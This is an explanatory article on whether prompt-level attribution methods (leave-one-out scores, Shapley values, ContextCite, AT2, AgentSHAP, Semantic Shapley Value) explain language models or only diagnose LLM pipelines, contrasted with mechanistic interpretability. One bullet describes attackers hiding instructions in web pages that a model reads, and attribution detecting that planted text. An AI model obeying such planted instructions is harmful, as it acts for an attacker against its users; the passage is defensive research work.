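# Do prompt-level attributions explain how language models work, or only help diagnose LLM pipelines?

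## What are prompt-level attribution and mechanistic interpretability?

Prompt-level attribution and mechanistic interpretability are two ways to account for the output of a language model, or of several language models working on one task. Prompt-level attribution scores each part of a prompt, each tool or each agent by its effect on the output, using only the text that goes in and comes out. Mechanistic interpretability explains an output by the computation inside the network. Researchers disagree about whether attribution scores explain anything about how language models work or only help people find what to repair, though part of the disagreement is about terminology.

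### From a network to a pipeline

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce a longer text, the software around the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same input can lead to different outputs.

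The network first turns the text's tokens into lists of numbers. Each layer then computes something from the current numbers and adds the result to them. If h₀ is the starting numbers and F₁, F₂ and so on are the layers' computations, then h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀), h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁), and so on. The network converts the numbers after the last layer into probabilities for the next word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes the running total as a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They differ from text to text, while the weights, which training has fixed and which determine what each layer computes, stay the same.

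A prompt is the text someone gives a language model to get it to do something. Developers usually put a system prompt, which the user does not see, before the user's text to set the model's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the weights, so a sentence added to a prompt can affect the output only through the activations. Prompt-level attribution compares the outputs with and without that sentence. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside the model between the prompt and the output.

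An agent combines a language model with the code that runs it. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and the harness is ordinary computer code that builds the prompts, calls tools such as a search engine and feeds the results back to the model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an agent as something that uses a language model as its reasoning engine but is not itself a language model. A pipeline is a set of calls to language models, with their prompts, tools and messages, arranged to do one task. Each agent in a pipeline has one role and consists of a model with its own prompt and tools. Two agents can use the same model and differ only in their prompts.

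A trace is the record of one run of a pipeline. According to Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, it typically holds the agent's actions, tool calls and tool outputs, along with timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states. They separate what the agent sent to a tool from what the tool returned, so that a reader can tell the agent's own assertions from outside evidence.

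A trace, the record of an agent's run, needs a different kind of explanation from a single prediction. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a single prediction as y = f(x), with one input and one output, and an agent's run as a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …) of states, actions and observations. Success or failure is a property of the whole sequence, and a mistake at one step may cause problems several steps later. The states include things like the agent's memory and the documents it has retrieved, but an ordinary trace doesn't include the model's activations.

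All this depends on the difference between a model and a system built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and proposed defining a present-day AI model as trained parameters together with their architecture. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under these definitions, a model alone is never a system. In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission similarly says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

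The distinction between a model and the system built around it can affect who is held responsible for an output. Sun and colleagues describe how a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the material. An explanation of why a system produced an answer may likewise concern the network, the prompts and code around it, or both.

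### One pipeline and two questions about it

For example, a pipeline that answers factual questions might have three agents. A retriever turns the question into a search query and fetches passages from a collection of documents. A writer gets the question and the passages and drafts an answer. A checker gets the question, the passages and the draft, and approves the draft or corrects it. The final answer is right for 80% of a large set of test questions.

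Suppose one of the questions asks what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The retriever fetches two passages, one giving 1923 as the year construction began and the other giving 1932 as the year the bridge opened. The writer drafts "1932", the checker approves it, and the user gets the right answer. The trace shows each of these steps in words.

To find out which part mattered, an engineer can change the pipeline and run it again without the second passage, without the checker, or with a weaker model as the writer. A leave-one-out score measures how the result changes when only one part is removed, and a Shapley value averages a part's effect over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Either can be calculated for the one answer about the bridge or for the 80% over the whole test set, and the results may differ. For example, the checker changed nothing in the bridge run but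 may have corrected many other answers.

The parts can be small or large. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores the sentences of a prompt using a separate model trained on observed prompts and responses, so scoring requires no further calls to the language model. *AgentSHAP* (2025) scores the tools available to an agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores whole agents. Three agents work on separate portions of a medical task, and the workflow then combines their outputs. The agents in the bridge example are less independent, because the writer can only use what the retriever has found.

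*How did the network compute the answer?* This question is about what happened inside the writer's call, between the prompt and the "1932". The prompt contained both years, and somewhere in the layers the activations shifted towards one of them. A mechanistic account would identify those activations and the steps that led from them to the answer. It would support this with experiments on the network itself, such as activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. The account might describe a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out the behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the aim to decompiling a program, which means recovering readable code from the binary file that a computer executes.

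Answering the two questions also requires different access. Anyone who can run the pipeline can score its parts, and some methods need only records of earlier runs. Mechanistic work requires the model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues note that this restricts most of it to small models and narrow tasks, except where the developers of the largest models do the work themselves.

The parts of a pipeline are also connected differently from the parts of a network. In a pipeline like this one, the agents exchange text. The writer receives the retriever's passages but none of its activations, so a complete trace contains everything that passed from one to the other. Inside the network, each layer passes numbers to the next, and the trace contains none of them. An agent is therefore a use of a model rather than a piece of its network. If the writer and the checker run on the same model, removing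 the checker removes one use of that model but none of its weights.

### The meanings of "attribution" and "prompt-level"

Researchers use the word "attribution" for several things. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, data attribution scores training examples, and component attribution scores units inside the network, such as neurons, layers or attention heads (the units that bring in information from other positions in the text). They argue that the three kinds share techniques and differ mainly in what they are applied to. For example, one can remove a sentence, a training example or a neuron and measure what changes.

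That shared arithmetic makes the word "component" easy to misread. In mechanistic interpretability, a component is part of the network, whereas component-level attribution in a pipeline scores whole agents, tools or retrieved documents. The same formula may give a high score to the checker or to a neuron, even though they are entirely different kinds of objects.

Some attribution methods score parts of the prompt but need access to the network to compute the scores. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, includes methods that score the words of a prompt by gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. The sense of prompt-level attribution that matters for pipelines is narrower, covering only methods that score parts of the prompt using evidence from outside the network.

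Attribution can also mean citing a document that supports a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution. Whether the document supports the statement doesn't depend on which model produced the statement. Contributive attribution identifies what influenced the model's output. The 2023 paper used that term only for training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) applied it to the material in a prompt.

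The two kinds of attribution can give different results when a model gets its material wrong. If the writer had answered that the bridge opened in 1923, a search for supporting text would find nothing, but contributive attribution could still identify the passage about the start of construction as the source of the error. A passage can also support an answer without having affected it. Prompt-level attribution aims to be contributive, though its methods differ in how directly they test for influence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, for example, describes its approach as observational and does not attempt causal modelling.

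The term "prompt-level" can also be confusing because some mechanistic methods work on one prompt at a time too. The best-known is circuit tracing, which *WASD* (2026) credits to the AI company Anthropic. Circuit tracing builds a replacement model that approximates the network with units that are easier to interpret, then draws a graph of how those units affected one another and the output on a particular prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) calls this a "prompt-specific attribution graph", which could easily be mistaken for prompt-level attribution.

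They differ in the contents of the graph. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the candidate next words, and the features between them, which are patterns of activation at particular layers and positions. For the writer's call, the graph might run from "opened" and "1932" in the second passage through a series of features to "1932" in the answer. Prompt-level attribution includes only the two ends of that graph. The "prompt" in its name refers to what gets scored, not to the fact that the analysis covers a single prompt.

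### Three positions on what the scores explain

The strictest position is that the scores are only diagnostics. Bau Lab writes that attribution shows a researcher "what the model used, not how it was processed internally", and advises combining it with an analysis of circuits. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a reason for this position. It holds that an explanation of a network has to match the network's intermediate steps, not just its outputs. Scores computed from text alone contain no such steps. Someone who takes this view can still accept that the scores would lead an engineer to repair the retriever before the checker.

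Other researchers focus on the pipeline rather than the network. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether the right unit of analysis is the model, the system or its environment, since an ability that a bare model lacks may appear once a harness or other agents are added. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) argues that groups of language-model agents can be interpretable even though each agent is complex, because people can question the agents and observe the traces they leave in a shared environment. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats changes to a prompt and changes to activations as causal interventions at different levels of one system.

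One can build a middle position from these ideas. Retrieving, drafting and checking are real steps that affect one another, so they may amount to a mechanism of the pipeline, and the scores would be partial evidence about it. This position is compatible with the strict view of the network. People can still disagree about whether an arrangement of prompts and messages counts as a mechanism, or whether the word should be kept for what happens inside the model.

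A third position is that the standard the scores should meet depends on the purpose of the explanation. Vineis and colleagues observe that most work on traces serves developers who want to know why an agent failed, and they design their own explanations for end users who want to know how it arrived at its result. Chaduvula and colleagues want to know why an agent chose a certain tool or failed to recover from an error, and they state that they do not aim at mechanistic interpretability of the model. The engineer who has to raise the 80% needs to know which agent to change, and the user who asked about the bridge may be satisfied to learn which passage the answer came from. A researcher who wants to predict how the writer's network will handle conflicting dates in unfamiliar documents may get little help from either answer.

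## How are prompt parts and agents scored?

Most scoring methods rerun a prompt or pipeline with some of its parts changed. They differ in what counts as a part, what replaces it, what they measure and how they combine the results of many runs. Because reruns take a lot of compute, much recent research is about getting similar scores from fewer of them.

### Parts, reference states and measures

A part can be a word, a sentence, a document, a tool or a whole agent. Smaller parts locate an influence more precisely, but there are more of them to test, and they depend more on their neighbours. *ContextCite* gives the example of a prompt that places John in Boston, then Charlie in New York, then says "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Removing the sentence about Charlie changes the meaning of the last sentence, because "he" now refers to John.

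The reference state is what replaces a part during the test. For a sentence, it is usually nothing, but the choice is harder for an agent. If the engineer removes the writer from the bridge pipeline, the checker has no draft to check and the user gets no answer. If the engineer replaced the writer with a weaker model, the user would still get an answer, so the writer's score would be different.

The engineer also has to choose a measure. For a whole test set, the obvious one is the success rate. For a single response, researchers often use the probability that the model would give the same response again, which they compute by running the original response through the model without generating a new one. Others compare the meaning of a new response with that of the original, or have an LLM judge score the new response against a rubric (a list of things a good answer should contain).

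The measure affects what a high score means. Suppose the writer had wrongly answered "1923". The passage about the start of construction gets a high score if the measure is the probability of "1923", but a negative score if the measure is correctness, because removing the passage makes a correct answer more likely.

Results also vary when nothing has changed, so measuring small scores reliably takes many runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a test in which an LLM judge graded 206 rubric items three times each, with its randomness setting at zero. The three grades still disagreed on 5% of the items when all the agents took part, and on 22% for at least one combination of agents.

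### Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values

Suppose the engineer runs the test set with every possible combination of the three agents and gets these success rates:

| Agents present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Retriever | 0 |
| Writer | 0.4 |
| Checker | 0 |
| Retriever and writer | 0.7 |
| Retriever and checker | 0 |
| Writer and checker | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.8 |

The writer alone answers 40% of the questions correctly, using what its model learned in training. The other two agents can't answer any questions without the writer, because one only supplies passages and the other only corrects drafts.

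Let N be the set of all the parts and v(S) the result when only the parts in S are present. The leave-one-out score of part i is then

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

This is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the retriever, 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the writer, and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for the checker. These add up to 1.2, but the whole pipeline scores only 0.8.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine that the agents join the pipeline one at a time, and credit each with the change in the success rate when it joins. The credit depends on who is already there, so one averages over all the possible orders:

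| Order of joining | Retriever | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, writer, checker | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Retriever, checker, writer | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Writer, retriever, checker | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Writer, checker, retriever | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Checker, retriever, writer | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Checker, writer, retriever | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.15** | **0.60** | **0.05** |
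| **Leave-one-out score** | **0.3** | **0.8** | **0.1** |

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same parts come before part i. With n parts in total, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. For the retriever, this gives ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 0.3 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.15.

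The Shapley values add up to 0.8 because every row of the table does. Each order starts with no agents and a success rate of 0 and ends with all three agents and a rate of 0.8, so the changes in between must total 0.8. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the full pipeline's success rate. In this pipeline, the writer achieves 0.4 alone, combining it with the retriever adds 0.3, and combining it with the checker adds 0.1. Removing the writer loses all three amounts, but removing the retriever also loses the 0.3, and removing the checker also loses the 0.1. Leave-one-out scores therefore count each joint gain twice, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two agents.

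The leave-one-out score is still the right measure if the engineer wants to know how much the current pipeline would lose without the checker, which is 0.1. The checker's Shapley value of 0.05 is an average over several pipelines, most of which nobody would build.

Leave-one-out scores are more misleading when parts duplicate one another. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them loses no points, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0, but a Shapley value of 14/3. An engineer who removed all three agents because of their zero scores would lose all 14 points.

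People often describe the Shapley value as the fair way to assign credit because it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the total, which is v(N) minus the result with no parts. Parts that make the same difference in every combination get the same score. A part that never makes a difference gets 0. A part's score on the sum of two measures is the sum of its scores on each. These conditions specify how to divide the total among the parts, without describing how the parts produced it.

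Exact Shapley values also require a lot of computation. The formula for one part uses every set of the other parts, both with and without that part. This covers all 2ⁿ subsets of the n parts, since each part is either in or out. Three agents require 8 combinations, eight tools require 256, twenty parts require about a million, and a document of 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10²⁹. Leave-one-out scores require only n + 1 runs, or n + 1 passes through the test set.

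Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a random sample of subsets or orders, or change the problem to one that takes less computation to solve. For example, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous version, the Aumann–Shapley value, to score about 1,670 times as many agents as before.

### Fitting a formula to random removals

*ContextCite* scores the sentences of a long context without testing each one separately. It starts from a response that the model has already given, or from one statement in it, and proceeds as follows:

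1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, with each source having a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability p that the model would give the original response from what is left, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times.
5. Find the weights w₁, w₂, …, w_d that best predict the log-odds with the formula b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed and 0 if it didn't.

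The weights are the scores. The method converts probabilities to log-odds because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a sum of weights can take any value. It finds the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k out of d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log d, which is much slower than growth in proportion to d. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctica. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

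A formula of this kind can't represent a part that matters only when another part is present. For example, fitting it to the eight success rates of the bridge pipeline by ordinary least squares, with no penalty and no log-odds, gives weights of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.05, and a b of −0.1. The weights match the Shapley values because no gain in this pipeline requires all three agents at once, though in general the two can differ. The fitted formula predicts success rates of 0.05 for the retriever alone and 0.7 for the full pipeline, but the true rates are 0 and 0.8. The scores look reasonable, but they don't show that the retriever is useless without the writer.

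The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. First, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. A better method should find sources whose removal causes a larger fall. Second, they removed new random selections of sources, predicted each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score.

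These tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini as the models. Two datasets contain questions about Wikipedia text, and the third contains news articles to summarise. With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradients, attention weights and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also found more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, which fits the same type of formula but weights the runs so that the results estimate Shapley values. Both accuracy tests measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing text, so a method could do perfectly without providing any information about how the network used the text.

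The researchers also tested three uses:

- **Checking answers.** They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones much better than giving it the whole context again.
- **Shortening the context.** Having the model answer again from only the highest-scoring sources improved its answers on both datasets. This may seem odd, since those sources had led to the original answer. The researchers' explanation is that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misreads them when there is a lot of irrelevant text around them.
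- **Finding planted instructions.** An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that a model will read. The planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets were small, with 20 handwritten attacks in one and 22 computer-generated attacks in another.

In one of the failures in the third test, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and the method gave the highest score to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model refused to summarise the article even without the attack, so the method may well have found the real reason for the refusal.

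Some limits follow from the procedure. If the writer's model learned the bridge's opening date in training, removing the passage that gives the date may make little difference, so the passage gets a low score. A statement can also depend on the context through an earlier statement. If a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, and the sentence in the context that gave his year of birth may get no credit for the stated age.

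This second limit matters more for agents, whose messages build on one another over many steps. *Tokengeist* (2026) deals with it by repeating the scoring backwards from the final output, finding the text that influenced it, then the text that influenced that text, and so on. Applying *ContextCite* this way to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the share of true original sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Accuracy also improved for the links between steps, and for all four models tested.

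### Getting similar scores more cheaply

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate leave-one-out scores instead. They define the score of source sᵢ as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C∖{sᵢ}),

where R is the response, Q the question and C the context. A context with |C| sources takes |C| + 1 forward passes, each of which is one run of a text through the network. They use three main ways to reduce the cost:

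- **Reusing earlier work.** If two prompts begin with the same text, the network computes the same numbers for that text, so the software can store them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made scoring about 1.6 times faster.
- **Scoring in stages.** The method scores whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. This works because a paragraph's score was close to the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA.
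- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family calculates how likely the large model's response is with and without each source. Its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of Llama 70B when the small model had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion.

Together, these made scoring more than 300 times faster, so that scoring a response takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues tested the method on three question-answering datasets, with contexts ranging from Wikipedia articles to scientific papers, and repeated some of the tests with Qwen 72B. They judged it by how well it recovered the few sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores. The results for small models also show that similar scores are poor evidence that two networks work in the same way, since a network with 1 billion parameters can't have the same internal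 structure as one with 70 billion.

Reusing earlier computation changes the scores only by tiny rounding errors, but the other two shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that all the leave-one-out values can be estimated at once to within an error proportional to ε, using a number of model evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. That number doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Their method assigns each token a value from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and calculates how the output responds to small changes in these values in random directions. It then uses those responses to estimate what would happen if one token's value were raised to 1.

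The proof assumes that the output is stable, which roughly means that the higher-order terms in its response to the dials shrink quickly. The researchers also prove that, for stable outputs, no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. They checked the assumption and tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a small retrieval task, so how well the method works for the largest models is still unclear. The method also needs access to the network's internals, because it uses gradients and turns the dials by adjusting attention scores.

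AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, uses the network in another way. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that position. Averaging these weights over all the heads is an easy way to score sources, but an unreliable one. In the *ContextCite* tests it did almost as well as the fitted formula for Llama-3-8B and much worse for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how far to rely on each head. The score of source sᵢ is

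Σ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(sᵢ),

where Aₗₕ(sᵢ) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the source while the model writes the response, and θₗₕ is that head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, made 32 random removals in each and looked for the values that best predicted the effects.

This training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one pass. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on four datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. They also used it to score the sentences of a reasoning model's written thoughts by their effect on its final answer. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate formula to each response with many reruns, even when trained on a general dataset rather than the task in question. When they used the scores to remove less important passages from HotpotQA prompts, the answers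 improved more than they did with a formula fitted to 32 reruns.

AT2 uses attention weights from inside the network, but it doesn't provide a mechanistic explanation. It produces one score per source, just as methods that never look inside the network do. The coefficients show which heads' attention helps predict the effect of removing text, but not what information those heads carry or what later layers do with it. A head could have a high coefficient because it attends to the same sentences as the heads that actually affect the answer. Training can't distinguish such a head from the ones that affect the answer, because each removal hides a source from every head at once. To find out what a particular head does, a researcher would have to change that head alone.

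All the methods so far need either the network itself or its output probabilities, which some companies don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* needs only text. Its method trains one network to tell a model's real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, then trains a second to pick out the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen part of the response. The paper tests this on conversational answers and factual biographies. The evidence is weaker than it would be with reruns, because the method uses patterns in other prompts and responses to predict which sentences had an influence, and doesn't check what happens when those sentences are removed from the prompt.

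### Sampling combinations of tools

*AgentSHAP* estimates Shapley values for the tools available to an agent. It runs the agent first with all its tools, then without each tool in turn, and then with a random sample of other combinations. The value v(S) of a set of tools S is the similarity in meaning between the agent's response with only those tools and its response with all of them. A calculator can therefore get a high score for leading the agent to a wrong answer.

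With eight tools and half of the remaining combinations sampled, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256. But with 20 tools, half of the combinations is still more than 500,000, so users with many tools must sample a much smaller share and accept less precise scores.

The tests used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from API-Bank, a set of tools and queries for testing agents. Most queries had an obvious right tool, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a stock-price service for share prices. The scores were very similar across three repetitions with nine prompts. When the researcher added four irrelevant tools to the three useful ones, the expected tool averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07, and the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

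In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. *AgentSHAP* presents this as evidence that the scores reflect the tools' real importance. But the method already uses the effect of removing each tool to calculate its score, so the test mostly confirms that the scores are consistent with the data behind them. The paper also acknowledges that the scores don't show which tools work well together or whether the order of calls mattered.

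### Scoring agents from a single trace

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* introduced the Semantic Shapley Value in July 2026. This method scores agents without any reruns, using one trace and a rubric that gives points for particular statements in the output. A language model reads the trace, follows each of those statements back to the earlier statements it came from, and notes which agent was responsible for each link. The method uses these links to work out which groups of agents would have been enough to produce each statement, then applies the Shapley formula to those groups.

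For example, suppose a diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent A extracted the symptoms, agent B inferred the diagnosis from them, and agent C reached the same diagnosis directly from the notes, so the diagnosis needs either A and B together or C alone. If the agents join one at a time, A completes the diagnosis in only one of the six possible orders (B, then A, then C), so its score is 10/6, or about 1.67. B's score is the same, and C gets the remaining 6.67.

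The links replace reruns but don't contain the same information. In the bridge run, a reader of the trace could follow the answer "1932" back through the draft to the second passage, and would give the retriever part of the credit. But the writer can answer 40% of the questions alone, and the trace can't show whether this is one of them. The researchers prove that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value under certain conditions, including that the result depends only on which agents are present, every relevant step is visible, and the order of the agents makes no difference.

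The main test met these conditions by design, because its three medical agents worked independently. It used 50 questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading rubrics. The table compares each method's scores with exact Shapley values. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the agents in the same order.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact values | Calls to a model per question |
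|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| LLM judge estimating each agent's share | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Semantic Shapley Value | 0.814 | 13.7 |

The new method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation, and its results were much closer to the exact shares than an LLM judge's direct estimates were. With four agents, it used 93.3% fewer calls, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

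The researchers also tried the method on four workflows in which agents depended on one another: summarising meetings, calculating from tables, applying legal rules and giving safe medical advice. There were no correct scores to compare with, so they damaged or removed each agent in turn and checked whether the agents with high scores caused the largest losses. The average rank correlation between scores and losses was 0.868 when they inserted moderately or severely false content, 0.810 when they removed the agent and 0.612 when the false content was mild. Each ranking covered only five agents, one of which just passed the text on. Rankings also omit the size of each agent's effect. In the medical workflow, the agent that recommended the next step had 22% of the total score but caused 78% of the total loss when the researchers removed agents one at a time.

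Because the method depends on the language model's reading of the trace, the researchers tested 160 of the links it reported. They deleted the earlier statements that supposedly supported a later one, then reran the agent that had produced the later statement. That statement appeared 96% of the time with the original text, 96% of the time after a rewording that kept the meaning, and 2% of the time after the deletion. Of the 160 links, 149 passed. This is good evidence that most of the links the model reported were real, but it doesn't show how many links the model missed.

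Different language models also drew different links from the same traces. The links from four other models overlapped with Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 6% to 55%. The final rankings of agents still had correlations of at least 0.81, partly because two models can divide an agent's reasoning into different steps and still credit the same agent. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the account of the reasoning behind them.

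An agent with a low score can still harm the output. In one workflow, several specialist agents worked in parallel and a final agent merged and formatted their results. The final agent scored very low because it added little content of its own, but tampering with it sharply reduced the quality of the output.

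## What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network?

A mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe the computation between a prompt and its output, which prompt-level scores leave out. Researchers disagree about how much of that computation an explanation has to cover, and even about what "mechanistic" means.

### Four uses of "mechanistic"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The last column of this table applies each use to prompt-level attribution.

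| Use | What counts as mechanistic | Does prompt-level attribution count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate activations | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any work by the community that calls its field mechanistic interpretability | Only if a member of that community does it |
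| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI models | Yes |

In its narrow technical use, "mechanistic" describes methods that are causal and examine what happens between input and output. Saphra and Wiegreffe exclude tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that only correlate activations with something else. A leave-one-out score is causal, because someone removes part of the input and measures how the output changes, but it doesn't examine what happens in between.

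Some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it covers the whole path from input to output. For example, a model that reads "ABABA" can predict "B" using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier "A" and the token that followed it. Describing these heads explains one step, but not how the network recognises the repeating pattern or how it turns the heads' output into a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this stricter definition would exclude most early work in the field, and that few researchers have adopted it.

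The broad technical use of "mechanistic" covers AT2 because the method uses attention weights, even though it produces only one score per source.

The cultural uses of "mechanistic" depend more on who did the work than on its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a popular guide in which Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper he credited with the technique that way. Used like this, the label is a poor guide to what the work explains, so only the technical uses help decide what prompt-level scores can explain.

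The history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" shows why people contrast mechanisms with attributions. Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. At the time, most interpretability research dealt with image classifiers, and its main method was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. Olah has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which other researchers increasingly doubted.

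A saliency map is an attribution that scores pixels, much as prompt-level attribution scores sentences, so the term "mechanistic" originally distinguished circuits from this kind of result. But researchers who study circuits now use gradient-based attribution too, often to score parts inside the network.

### Four conditions for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the kind of explanation it produces. The explanation must be:

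- **Model-level.** It explains why the network gives each possible next token the probability it does. It doesn't cover the software that chooses tokens, calls tools or combines several models.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist, and not just to useful fictions. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, they have described a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
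- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the process step by step, without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" is a general law that applies to a hot metal rod. The mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate more when heated, which increases the average distance between them.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

A *ContextCite* score arguably meets three of these conditions. Suppose it measures how much the passage mentioning 1932 affected the writer's probability of answering "1932". The score concerns the network's own probabilities, the passage really exists, and removing more text could show the score is wrong. But the score doesn't describe any steps between the passage and the answer, so it isn't causal-mechanistic. A score for a whole agent also fails the first condition, because an agent is more than a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the restriction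 to models by the field's history, which leaves open whether a pipeline could have its own mechanism.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps match the network's own. Explanatory faithfulness requires the activations sᵢ that the explanation predicts at layer i to be close to the network's real activations xᵢ, at every layer and for all the inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

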